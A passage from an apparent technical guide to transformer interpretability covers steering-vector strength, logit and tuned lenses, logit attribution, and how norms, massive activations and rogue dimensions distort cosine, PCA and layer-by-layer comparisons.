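If the prompt also needs steering, the method can skip the first token and any other token whose norm is, for example, more than ten times the median. Skipping these tokens works with every parametrisation and still lets the steering strength vary with each token's norm, which is useful in models such as Gemma 2 9B, where norms vary widely.

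Another option is to use the median norm of the ordinary tokens as the scale for all of them:

$$h' = h + r\,\mathrm{median}(\|h\|)\,\hat v$$

In LLaMA2-7B, this adds 9.5 at every token for $r = 0.5$ and barely changes the first token. It suits instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, where the norms of generated tokens vary by 11% to 16%.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

1. **Measure the norms.** Record them at the layer and hook point where the vector will go, with the same precautions as for a norm curve and on texts like those the steered model will handle. Measure prompt tokens and generated tokens separately.
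2. **Scale the vector.** Divide the steering vector by its norm, and compute its cosine with ordinary streams to see whether the simple formula $\arctan(r)$ is accurate enough.
3. **Sweep $r$.** Values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 cover turns of up to 45°. Finer steps below 0.6 are worthwhile, because perplexity can rise steeply around that value. Run a random vector of the same norm as a control, since any large enough addition changes the text.
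4. **Score the concept and the fluency separately.** Xenos and colleagues asked a language model to rate each in its own call for AxBench. For personality and emotion, they chose the strongest effect among settings where fluency and relevance to the prompt both scored at least 85 out of 100. That threshold affects the comparison. Plain difference-of-means vectors strengthened personality traits by 24% over the unsteered models at a threshold of 50, but by 18% at 85.
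5. **Check the fluency score.** On fluency, the language model's ratings correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.19), partly because people gave most texts the top score. The loss of the unsteered model on the steered text is a useful second measure, but repetitive text can score well on it, so a measure of how varied the words are should accompany it. Long outputs need testing as well as short ones.
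6. **Confirm on new prompts.** The best value in a sweep looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.
7. **Report the measured change.** Give the layer and hook point, the median norm, $r$, the tokens steered, and the turn and norm ratio measured at those tokens. For example: "after layer 20, median norm 100, $r = 0.3$, generated tokens only, turn 17°, norm ratio 1.04". With these numbers, another researcher can reproduce the same turn in a model whose stream is ten times as long.

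## Reading logit-lens results

The logit lens shows which tokens a model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. It passes the residual stream from that layer through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's readings approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. Because the final normalisation divides out the stream's length, the same update can greatly change an early reading but barely affect a late one, when the stream has grown.

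### Deleting every later write

Let $h_\ell$ be a token's stream after layer $\ell$, and let $w_j$ be the writes that later blocks add to it. The model's logits and the logit lens reading are

$$\text{logits} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{j>\ell} w_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens formula differs from the formula for the model's output only by omitting the sum of the later blocks' updates. In a pre-norm model, the logit lens therefore gives exactly the output that the model would produce if every later block wrote zero. At the last layer, no later blocks remain, so the reading equals the model's output.

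The logit lens skips every layer after the one it reads, which is a large change to the model when that layer is early. If the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows from norm 100 after layer 5 to norm 488 after layer 41, layers 6 through 41 must together add a vector of norm at least 388, which a reading at layer 5 leaves out.

### Why early readings look confident

The final normalisation rescales every residual stream to the same length, which is 40 in GPT-2 XL before the gain. Suppose an early block writes a vector with a component of 10 along a token's output direction, which is the row of the output matrix that gives the token's logit. Suppose also that this row has length one, the gain is one everywhere, and no later block writes anything in that direction.

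| | After layer 5 | After layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream norm | 100 | 488 |
| Component along the token's output direction | 10 | 10 |
| Component as a share of the norm | 10% | 2% |
| Factor applied by the normalisation | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| Token's logit | 4.0 | 0.82 |
| Probability against one rival token with logit 0 | 98% | 69% |

The write remained in the stream, but its logit fell by a factor of almost five because the rest of the stream grew. Part of the confidence at layer 5 comes from the rescaling, which scales an early stream with a small norm up to the size of a complete one.

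A plot of this token's probability against depth would show a decline that looks like a later block suppressing the token. The component before normalisation, $u \cdot h_\ell$ for a token with output direction $u$, stays at 10 if the stream merely grows, and falls if some block writes against $u$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the logit lens without the normalisation, as $W_{\text{out}}h_\ell$. In the example, this version gives a logit of 10 at both depths, so it shows whether the component is still in the stream but not how much it affects the model's output.

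The same effect complicates comparisons between neighbouring layers. Let $s_\ell = \sqrt d / \|h_\ell\|$ be the normalisation's factor. When a layer adds a write $w$, the token's logit changes by

$$s_{\ell+1}\,u\cdot w + (s_{\ell+1} - s_\ell)\,u\cdot h_\ell$$

The first term is the write's contribution, and the second is the change from rescaling what was already in the stream. If layer 6 lengthens the stream by 4.5% without writing anything along $u$, the first term is zero, but the token's logit still falls from 4.0 to 3.83.

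### Splitting the final logit among the writes

Logit attribution estimates how much each block contributes to the model's final prediction. It uses the normalisation factor from the complete final stream and holds it fixed. Because everything else is linear, the logit of token $y$ then splits into one term per write:

$$z_y = s\sum_i u_y \cdot w_i, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|h_{\text{final}}\|}$$

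The sum includes the embedding as a write, and $u_y$ includes the gain. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this split in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* to study how the layers' separate predictions combine.

The terms add up exactly to the final logit, but a term can differ from the effect of removing its write. Take a stream of width 4 that is the sum of two writes, $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 0, 0)$, and a token whose output direction is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The stream has norm 5, so $s = 0.4$ and the token's logit is 1.2. Attribution assigns all of this to the first write and nothing to the second. Without the second write, the norm would be 3 and the logit 2, so the second write lowers the logit by 0.8. Confidence neurons also act by changing the norm, so attribution with a frozen scale assigns them almost no effect. Baroni and colleagues found large errors of this kind for attention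 heads in GPT-2 Small.

The frozen scale also leaves out any effect a write has through later blocks. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes attention heads whose writes point towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed them. These heads get low scores even if the answer depends on them.

A term also matters only relative to the terms for other tokens. A write that adds the same amount to every token's logit, such as 3, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Measuring a write's effect on the difference between the correct token's logit and a rival's avoids this problem.

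### How the choice of scale reorders the layers

Some analyses scale each write by a different norm, which can change how the layers rank. The table compares three hypothetical writes in a model of width 1,600, treating layer 41 as the last. The stream's norm is 100 after layer 5, 194 after layer 20 and 488 after layer 41.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 41 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the write | 25 | 30 | 120 | |
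| Component along the token's output direction | 10 | 16 | 30 | |
| Logit with the final stream's scale | 0.82 | 1.31 | 2.46 | Layer 41 |
| Logit with the scale of the stream at that layer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.46 | Layer 5 |
| Logit when the write is normalised alone | 16 | 21 | 10 | Layer 20 |

The final residual stream's normalisation scale is the right one for splitting the model's actual output into contributions from each write. Using the scale at a given layer instead shows how much a write adds to the logit lens reading at that layer. Normalising a write by itself measures only how well its direction matches the token, so a tiny write can rank highest.

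The scale also matters when someone converts a single term into probabilities, as Kamigaito and colleagues do to compare each block's prediction with the correct answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a term that gives one token a logit of 0.82 and every other token 0 assigns that token a probability of about 0.005%. The prediction looks almost uniform, although the term clearly favours one token.

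### Measuring the logit lens's bias

The logit lens can also favour the wrong tokens systematically. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the probability of each vocabulary item over all positions in a dataset, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output. If $p(v)$ is the model's average for item $v$ and $q_\ell(v)$ is the lens's average, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

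$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

A lens can be wrong about individual tokens and still have zero bias. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, although the lens in this test also ran the model's last layer before decoding. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, on a geometric average. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

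The lens fails in other ways too. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current input token.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the logit lens deleting what later blocks write. If those writes are not zero on average, the rest of the model can come to rely on their average as a constant, and deleting it gives the final normalisation an unfamiliar input. They also found that a few outlier dimensions dominate the variation at some layers, and that the directions of variation in the residual stream gradually change with depth.

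In GPT-2, the last LayerNorm has a learned bias vector that adds the same logits to every reading, whatever the stream contains. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports a correlation of 0.66 between these logits and the log frequency of each token in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Common tokens therefore appear near the top of an early reading partly because this bias favors them.

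### What the tuned lens adds

The tuned lens corrects the stream before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$, which can translate the directions used at that layer into those at the end, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which can stand in for the average of the deleted writes. Belrose and colleagues initialized each $A_\ell$ to the identity and each $b_\ell$ to zero, then trained them to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and left the model unchanged. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

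The vector $b_\ell$ can also correct for norm growth. In the example above, adding a constant vector of length 478 at right angles to both the early stream and the token's output direction would raise the norm from 100 to 488. The early write would then give a logit of 0.82, as it does at the end. In practice, $b_\ell$ can only partly do this, because the sum of later writes differs between tokens, and the average of these sums is shorter than most of them. The lens is also trained to match predictions, not norms.

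In the models Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens had much lower bias and perplexity than the logit lens. They also checked whether the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time and measured the effect on the lens and on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model.

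A tuned lens can also translate a single head's write $w$ before it is scored for logit attribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* does this by replacing $u_y \cdot w$ with $u_y \cdot A_\ell w$. Because the correction is linear, it can't recover an effect that depends on the nonlinearity of a later feed-forward block.

### Readings from layer to layer

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the two lenses in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of WikiText. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first.

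| Stream read | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The relative gap between the lenses is largest at the embedding, where the tuned lens is right five times as often as the logit lens, and it disappears at the final layer. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly at first and fastest from layer 8 to layer 10, so the choice of lens affects accuracy in the early layers but not the timing of the rise.

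Under the tuned lens, 47% of tokens had the right prediction at some layer, compared with 39% at the final layer. For the 8% that were right only at an earlier layer, the model may have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. Some of these early correct predictions could be lucky guesses, because an early reading that always favours common words will sometimes be right.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used tuned lenses to examine such early guesses in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions differed from the final ones. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses that later layers refine.

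The lens's training offers another explanation. If an early stream contains little information about the next token, the lens best matches the final output by giving the model's average prediction, which frequent tokens dominate. The vector $b_\ell$ can supply this average even if no block has written it. Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens that support their view, but a lens trained to match the output can't by itself show which part of a reading comes from the model.

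They have better evidence for a different result. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the valid options reaching the top of the ranking by the middle layers, with the choice between them coming later. To test this, they replaced the stream at the answer position in Pythia 6.9B with one from a sentiment task at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it past the transition located with the lens. The intervention doesn't use the lens, so it confirms the timing independently.

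The logit lens can be better than the tuned lens for choosing a steering layer, even though the tuned lens predicts the output more accurately. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer in Gemma 2 2B for five families of tasks, and compared the choices with a search over all 26 layers. The logit lens found the best layer, or came close, for four of the five. The tuned lens did as well only for geography. For analogies, it picked a layer three away from the best one, where steering had 8% of the best layer's effect. The tuned lens tends to detect an answer in earlier layers because it can predict what later layers will add, but a steering vector works best where the model's own directions already line up with its output.

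Some results depend little on the choice of lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis on 100 yes-or-no question prompts with tuned lenses in place of the logit lens, and the results hardly changed. That check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

### Does the tuned lens skip intermediate steps?

Some questions require a model to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model can complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first working out France, then Paris. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens tends to jump to the final answer on such prompts. Barez and colleagues add that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

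A linear map trained to predict the model's output can read a concept from the residual stream before the model has written it there, because the training objective rewards anything that predicts the output. Suppose the direction for France has strength $x = 10$ in one text out of 100 and $x = 0$ in the rest. A later neuron writes the direction for Paris with strength $2\max(0, x - 5)$, which is 10 whenever France is present. A linear map fitted to these texts learns to add one unit of Paris for every unit of France, so it reads Paris from a stream that so far contains only France.

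The alternative that Gurnee and colleagues propose is the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the later layers with the average effect of a small change in the stream:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

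The average runs over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions $t$ and $t' \geq t$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the France example, the neuron has a slope of 2 in one text and is off in the other 99, so the average slope is 0.02. The Jacobian lens reads only 0.2 units of Paris and leaves France visible. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, makes the same argument more generally, saying that a tiny change doesn't set off the later computation that a fitted map would include.

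Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that it was built to predict the model's final output, so finding the answer at an early layer is a success. The causal test in Pythia 410M also shows that the lens doesn't rely on directions the model ignores. But that test doesn't settle the objection, because a direction for France affects both the lens's prediction and the model's output even if the lens maps it to Paris.

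The advantage of the Jacobian lens over the logit lens is also smaller than it first appears. According to the review, versions that count only the next token do only slightly better than the logit lens in quantitative tests, so most of the gain comes from counting later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. The review replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in the LessWrong replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

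### Readings at the first token

Massive activations make the logit lens nearly useless at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's norm is about 3,040, compared with about 19 for an ordinary token, so the final normalisation multiplies its coordinates by a factor 160 times smaller. A component of 2 along a vocabulary token's output direction contributes a logit of 0.04 at the first token and 6.7 at an ordinary one.

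The reading then comes almost entirely from the two massive coordinates. Because they hardly vary between texts, the logit lens should show nearly the same tokens for every text from layer 3 to layer 30. These tokens depend on the output matrix's weights for those two coordinates and don't indicate what the model will predict. In the last two layers, feed-forward blocks remove most of the massive activations, and the reading can change abruptly. The removal alone could cause this change by uncovering content that was already present, so the change may not mean that the prediction formed late.

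A tuned lens may not fix this. A vector $b_\ell$ sized for streams of norm 19 barely changes one of norm 3,040, unless $A_\ell$ also shrinks the two massive coordinates. Training does little to teach the lens this, because the first token is only one of the 2,048 in each training text. The same problem occurs at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, which also carries massive activations.

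As with norm curves, excluding the first token and any other token with an extreme norm keeps a layerwise accuracy curve from mixing two kinds of residual stream.

### Post-norm models

The plain logit lens does not carry over to post-norm models, which normalise the stream itself after every block. Deleting the later writes leaves the later normalisations in place:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_{\text{post}}(h_\ell) = W_{\text{out}}\,\tilde N_L\big(\cdots \tilde N_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)\big)$$

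Here each $\tilde N$ is one of the model's later normalisation steps without its bias vector. These steps can't be skipped, because their gains compound. If a coordinate's gain is 10% higher than the others' at ten steps in a row, its size relative to theirs grows by a factor of 2.6. Sandwich models don't need this change, because they normalise each write but not the running sum.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* developed this version of the lens for the post-norm network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the lens passes all 64 streams through the part of the network that selects a move. In a tournament between the layers, played with the moves the lens read from each one, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network, with most of the gain in the last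 four layers.

In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, the logit lens showed the correct move as a middle layer's top choice, but the network's final choice was wrong. Later writes probably did not gradually dilute the correct move, because in 63.4% of these puzzles it was still the top choice after the last attention block, and only the final feed-forward block displaced it. The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play over sacrifices. When they steered the network against this preference, it found the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

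## Comparing directions and activations across layers

Researchers often compare residual stream vectors using norms and cosine similarities, but what these measures mean depends on which vectors they describe.

| Comparison | What the norms show | What the cosine shows | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at one layer | How easily later writes can turn each stream | How much the raw coordinates overlap | A few large coordinates that most tokens share |
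| One token at two layers | How much the stream has grown | How far the stream has turned | Early writes that simply remain in the sum |
| One concept's direction at two layers | Mainly the scale of the stream at each layer | How much the two directions overlap | Early writes that remain, and blocks that read the stream differently |

### A few large coordinates can decide a cosine

Suppose two streams both have the value 100 in one coordinate. Their remaining coordinates form vectors of norm 50 at right angles to each other. The dot product is 10,000 and each squared norm is 12,500, so the cosine is 0.8, although the streams have only one coordinate in common. If the shared coordinate is $a$, the rest of each stream has norm $r$, and the cosine between the two remainders is $s$, then

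$$\cos = \frac{a^2 + s\,r^2}{a^2 + r^2}$$

The table applies this formula with $r = 50$.

| Shared coordinate | Cosine if the rest is unrelated ($s = 0$) | Cosine if the rest is similar ($s = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

A coordinate with the same value at every token pushes all cosines towards one but doesn't change how the pairs rank by similarity. A coordinate that varies between tokens can also change the ranking. For example, suppose the rest of each stream has norm 50 and is unrelated to the rest of the other. The cosine is 0.8 if the coordinate is 100 in both streams, but 0.33 if it is 100 in one and 20 in the other.

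### Rogue dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using versions with 12 layers and a width of 768. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and split the cosine between each pair's activations $u$ and $v$ into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\|v\|)$. A high average cosine between random tokens is called anisotropy.

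The table shows one late layer of each model. The last column gives the share of the variation in cosine similarity that is still explained after the three largest contributors are removed.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | Variation explained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
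| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

In word2vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied more than 10.5% of the average cosine.

Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. Its high average makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. Rogue dimensions also appear in BERT and RoBERTa, which are post-norm models, so resetting the stream's length after every block doesn't prevent them.

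Some rogue dimensions also depend on position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at the start of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

To test whether the models depend on these coordinates as heavily as the cosine does, Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. However, they zeroed each coordinate through the gain and bias of a LayerNorm, which leaves the other coordinates at their usual size. The test therefore does not measure any effect a large coordinate has by shrinking the others during normalisation.

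Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ as the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over many tokens,

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They compared standardising with three alternatives: subtracting the mean alone, subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components, and correlating the ranks of the coordinates. They tested each method against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved the match with human ratings in nearly every layer, except early ones in BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions still varied far more than the others.

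After standardisation, late layers matched the human ratings about as well as middle layers. Earlier studies had concluded that late layers lose word meaning, but the measure caused at least part of that apparent loss.

### Whether attention itself causes anisotropy

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high average cosines between hidden vectors in models that read characters or bytes. Because these models have few rare tokens, they dispute the earlier explanation that the training objective causes high cosines by pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction. Every layer of every speech model they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2, and several vision transformers also had high values. Most convolutional vision networks, which don't use attention, had low values.

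Godey and colleagues also added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs whatever the vector's size, and a longer vector concentrated attention on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. This made the attention scores larger, so they suggest that training favours sharp attention, which causes the drift.

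Two vision transformers, ViT and MiT, had low average cosine similarities, so self-attention may encourage anisotropy but doesn't force it. The training evidence also comes from only one random seed of one model.

The two accounts can both be true. Godey and colleagues explain why streams might drift in a shared direction, while Timkey and van Schijndel show that in four models this direction lies almost entirely along a few coordinates. An average cosine can't distinguish a drift along one coordinate from a drift spread over all of them. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes a similar limitation of IsoScore\*, a more elaborate measure. IsoScore\* depends only on the variances along the principal directions, so it shows how much anisotropy there is but not which directions it lies along.

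Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes the problem if the streams vary mostly along one coordinate, but not if they vary mostly along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, because every coordinate then has the same standard deviation. Removing the top principal component works in both cases.

### When a correction helps

Corrections can also remove useful information. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models that turn a sentence into one vector, using seven datasets of labeled sentence pairs. Nine were crowded, Parupudi's term for models in which a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance.

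In the crowded models, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels averaged 0.324. Removing the top ten principal components raised it to 0.417. In the other ten models, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.602 to 0.588, because their leading directions carry useful information. Removing ten random directions had little effect on the crowded models, so their gain came from removing the top components specifically.

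The best alternative to cosine, usually one that compares ranks or absolute differences, beat it by 0.055 on average in the crowded models and by 0.001 in the others. This gap barely changed when Parupudi first scaled every vector to length one, so norms don't explain it.

These results support checking before applying any correction, but they don't test standardising. They also concern whole sentences. GPT-2, the most extreme case, had 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Parupudi averaged GPT-2's token vectors, so the first token may account for part of this similarity.

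### How one token can distort PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Li and Subramani used it to count how many components explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in residual streams recorded at the nouns, verbs and adjectives of English sentences. The table gives the counts for the middle layer of six models.

| Model | Width | 50% | 70% | 90% |
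|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

Researchers have found that the collapse of variance onto one component coincides with very large activations, and a few tokens are enough to cause it. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token supplies about 98% of the total squared norm of a 512-token text, so the first component explains about as much of the variance. One first token in about 2,800 tokens would be enough for that component to explain 90%.

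A single dominant component therefore doesn't show that a model has compressed its ordinary tokens. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear classifier halfway through the model identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 95.9% accuracy across eight categories, which is more information than one component is likely to hold.

The results for Llama depend on whether the sample includes the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues list Llama 3 8B among models with massive activations, and Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the model's start token has about 100 times the norm of other tokens. Li and Subramani saw no massive activations in the model they label Llama 3 8B, probably because they recorded only words and so never the start token. Their list of model identifiers gives Llama 3.1 8B instead, but the first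 token also has a far larger norm than the others in that version.

The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not normally add a start token, so for these models the sample includes a first token whenever a sentence begins with a noun, verb or adjective. This explanation also fits Gemma 2 2B, which adds a start token, and OLMo 2 7B, where Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the start token and found the opposite geometry. They prove that if $M$ is the first token's squared norm and $R$ is the total squared norm of the other tokens, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix of streams satisfies

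$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other streams align with the first. Even if $\alpha$ is zero, one direction holds at least the first token's share of the total squared length.

The spread of activations over directions can be measured with an entropy, which is low when a few directions hold nearly all of the magnitude. In Llama 3 8B, this entropy fell to 0.02. Removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the start token kept it at 0.4 to 0.5 and also eliminated the attention sinks. Low entropy in middle layers has been interpreted as a phase in which the model compresses its representations.

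The proof needs only one token with a very large residual stream norm, however, so low entropy doesn't show what happens to the other tokens. In the word-only data for Llama 3.1 8B, the number of components needed for half the variance fell from 373 in the first layer to 240 in the middle, but the number needed for 90% rose from 1,722 to 2,051.

### One token at two layers

The stream at a later layer $m$ is the stream at an earlier layer $\ell$ plus the sum $W$ of all the writes in between. The cosine between the two is therefore

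$$\cos(h_\ell, h_m) = \frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|h_m\|}\left(1 + \frac{h_\ell \cdot W}{\|h_\ell\|^2}\right)$$

If the later writes are at right angles to the early stream, the bracket equals one and the cosine equals the early norm divided by the later norm. At GPT-2 XL's norm growth of 4.5% per layer, this baseline is 0.96 for adjacent layers, 0.64 for layers ten apart and 0.21 for layers 36 apart. Adjacent layers can therefore have a cosine of 0.96 simply because the later stream still contains the earlier one, even if everything the later layer writes is new.

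Dividing the cosine between the early and later residual streams by the ratio of their norms (early over later) shows how much the later writes changed the stream's component along its early direction. Suppose the norm grows from 100 to 155 and the cosine is 0.8. The norm ratio is 0.645, and the result is 0.8 / 0.645 = 1.24, so the later writes have increased that component by 24%. A result below one would mean that they had partly cancelled it.

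For a token with massive activations, the cosine between its residual streams at any two layers in the plateau is close to one. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token keeps nearly the same two large values from layer 3 to layer 30. Even if its other coordinates changed completely and grew to norm 100, the cosine would be above 0.999.

These comparisons make sense only within one model. Nothing aligns the coordinates of two models trained from different random seeds, so a low cosine similarity between their residual streams has no clear meaning.

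### A concept direction at two layers

Researchers usually find a concept's direction either as a difference of means or as the weights of a linear classifier, called a probe. The norms of these vectors mostly reflect the scale of the stream. If the stream and the concept's part of it both grow 4.9-fold, the difference of means becomes 4.9 times as long, while probe weights only $1/4.9$ as large produce the same score. One norm would then rise and the other fall, even though the concept's share of the stream hasn't changed. Dividing the difference of means by the median stream norm at its layer removes the effect of scale.

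A difference of means follows the same sum as the streams themselves:

$$\Delta_m = \Delta_\ell + \sum_j \Delta w_j$$

$\Delta w_j$ is the difference between the average writes of block $j$ for the two sets of examples. Suppose the difference at layer 10 has length 10, and the blocks between layers 10 and 20 add a difference of length 6 at right angles to it. The cosine between the directions at layers 10 and 20 is then 0.86. This would show that the early writes persist, but not that any block at layer 20 still uses them.

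A low cosine is also ambiguous. If later blocks add a difference of length 50 instead of 6, the cosine falls to 0.20 even though the early component is unchanged. Later blocks may also have written the same concept in a new direction, as when a neuron reads from one direction and writes to another.

Blocks at different layers also apply different gains and weights to the stream, so two orthogonal directions can have the same effect. For example, a neuron with input weights $(1, 1, 0)$ responds equally to $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$.

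Probes can also differ between layers even when the difference of means $\Delta$ is the same. The best linear probe for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, so it gives little weight to directions with a large variance. For example, if $\Delta$ is $(1, 1)$ at both layers and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 at the first layer, the probe there also points along $(1, 1)$. If the second coordinate's variance is 100 at the other layer, the probe there points along $(1, 0.01)$, and the cosine between the two probes is 0.71. Outlier dimensions, whose variance changes with depth, can cause such differences.

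### Testing a direction at another layer

Substituting one direction for another directly tests whether the two are interchangeable. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, did this for the average residual stream of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. This average keeps most feed-forward neurons inactive, so removing it activates many of them.

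At layer 10, Tuomi removed each stream's component along the unit mean direction $\hat m$ and added a component of the same size along a substitute direction $\hat c$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m + (h\cdot\hat m)\,\hat c$$

The table shows the increase in the share of strongly active neurons, normally about 1%, and the KL divergence between the original and new predictions.

| Substitute | Cosine with layer 10's mean | Increase in active neurons | KL divergence |
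|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.5 points | 0.516 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 7.8 points | 0.484 |
| Sum of output directions for common function words | 0.10 | 7.4 points | 0.395 |
| Layer 18's mean | 0.94 | 0.3 points | 0.004 |

Layer 18's mean direction works almost perfectly at layer 10. The experiment tested no substitute with a cosine between 0.10 and 0.94, so it doesn't show how quickly the function weakens as directions diverge.

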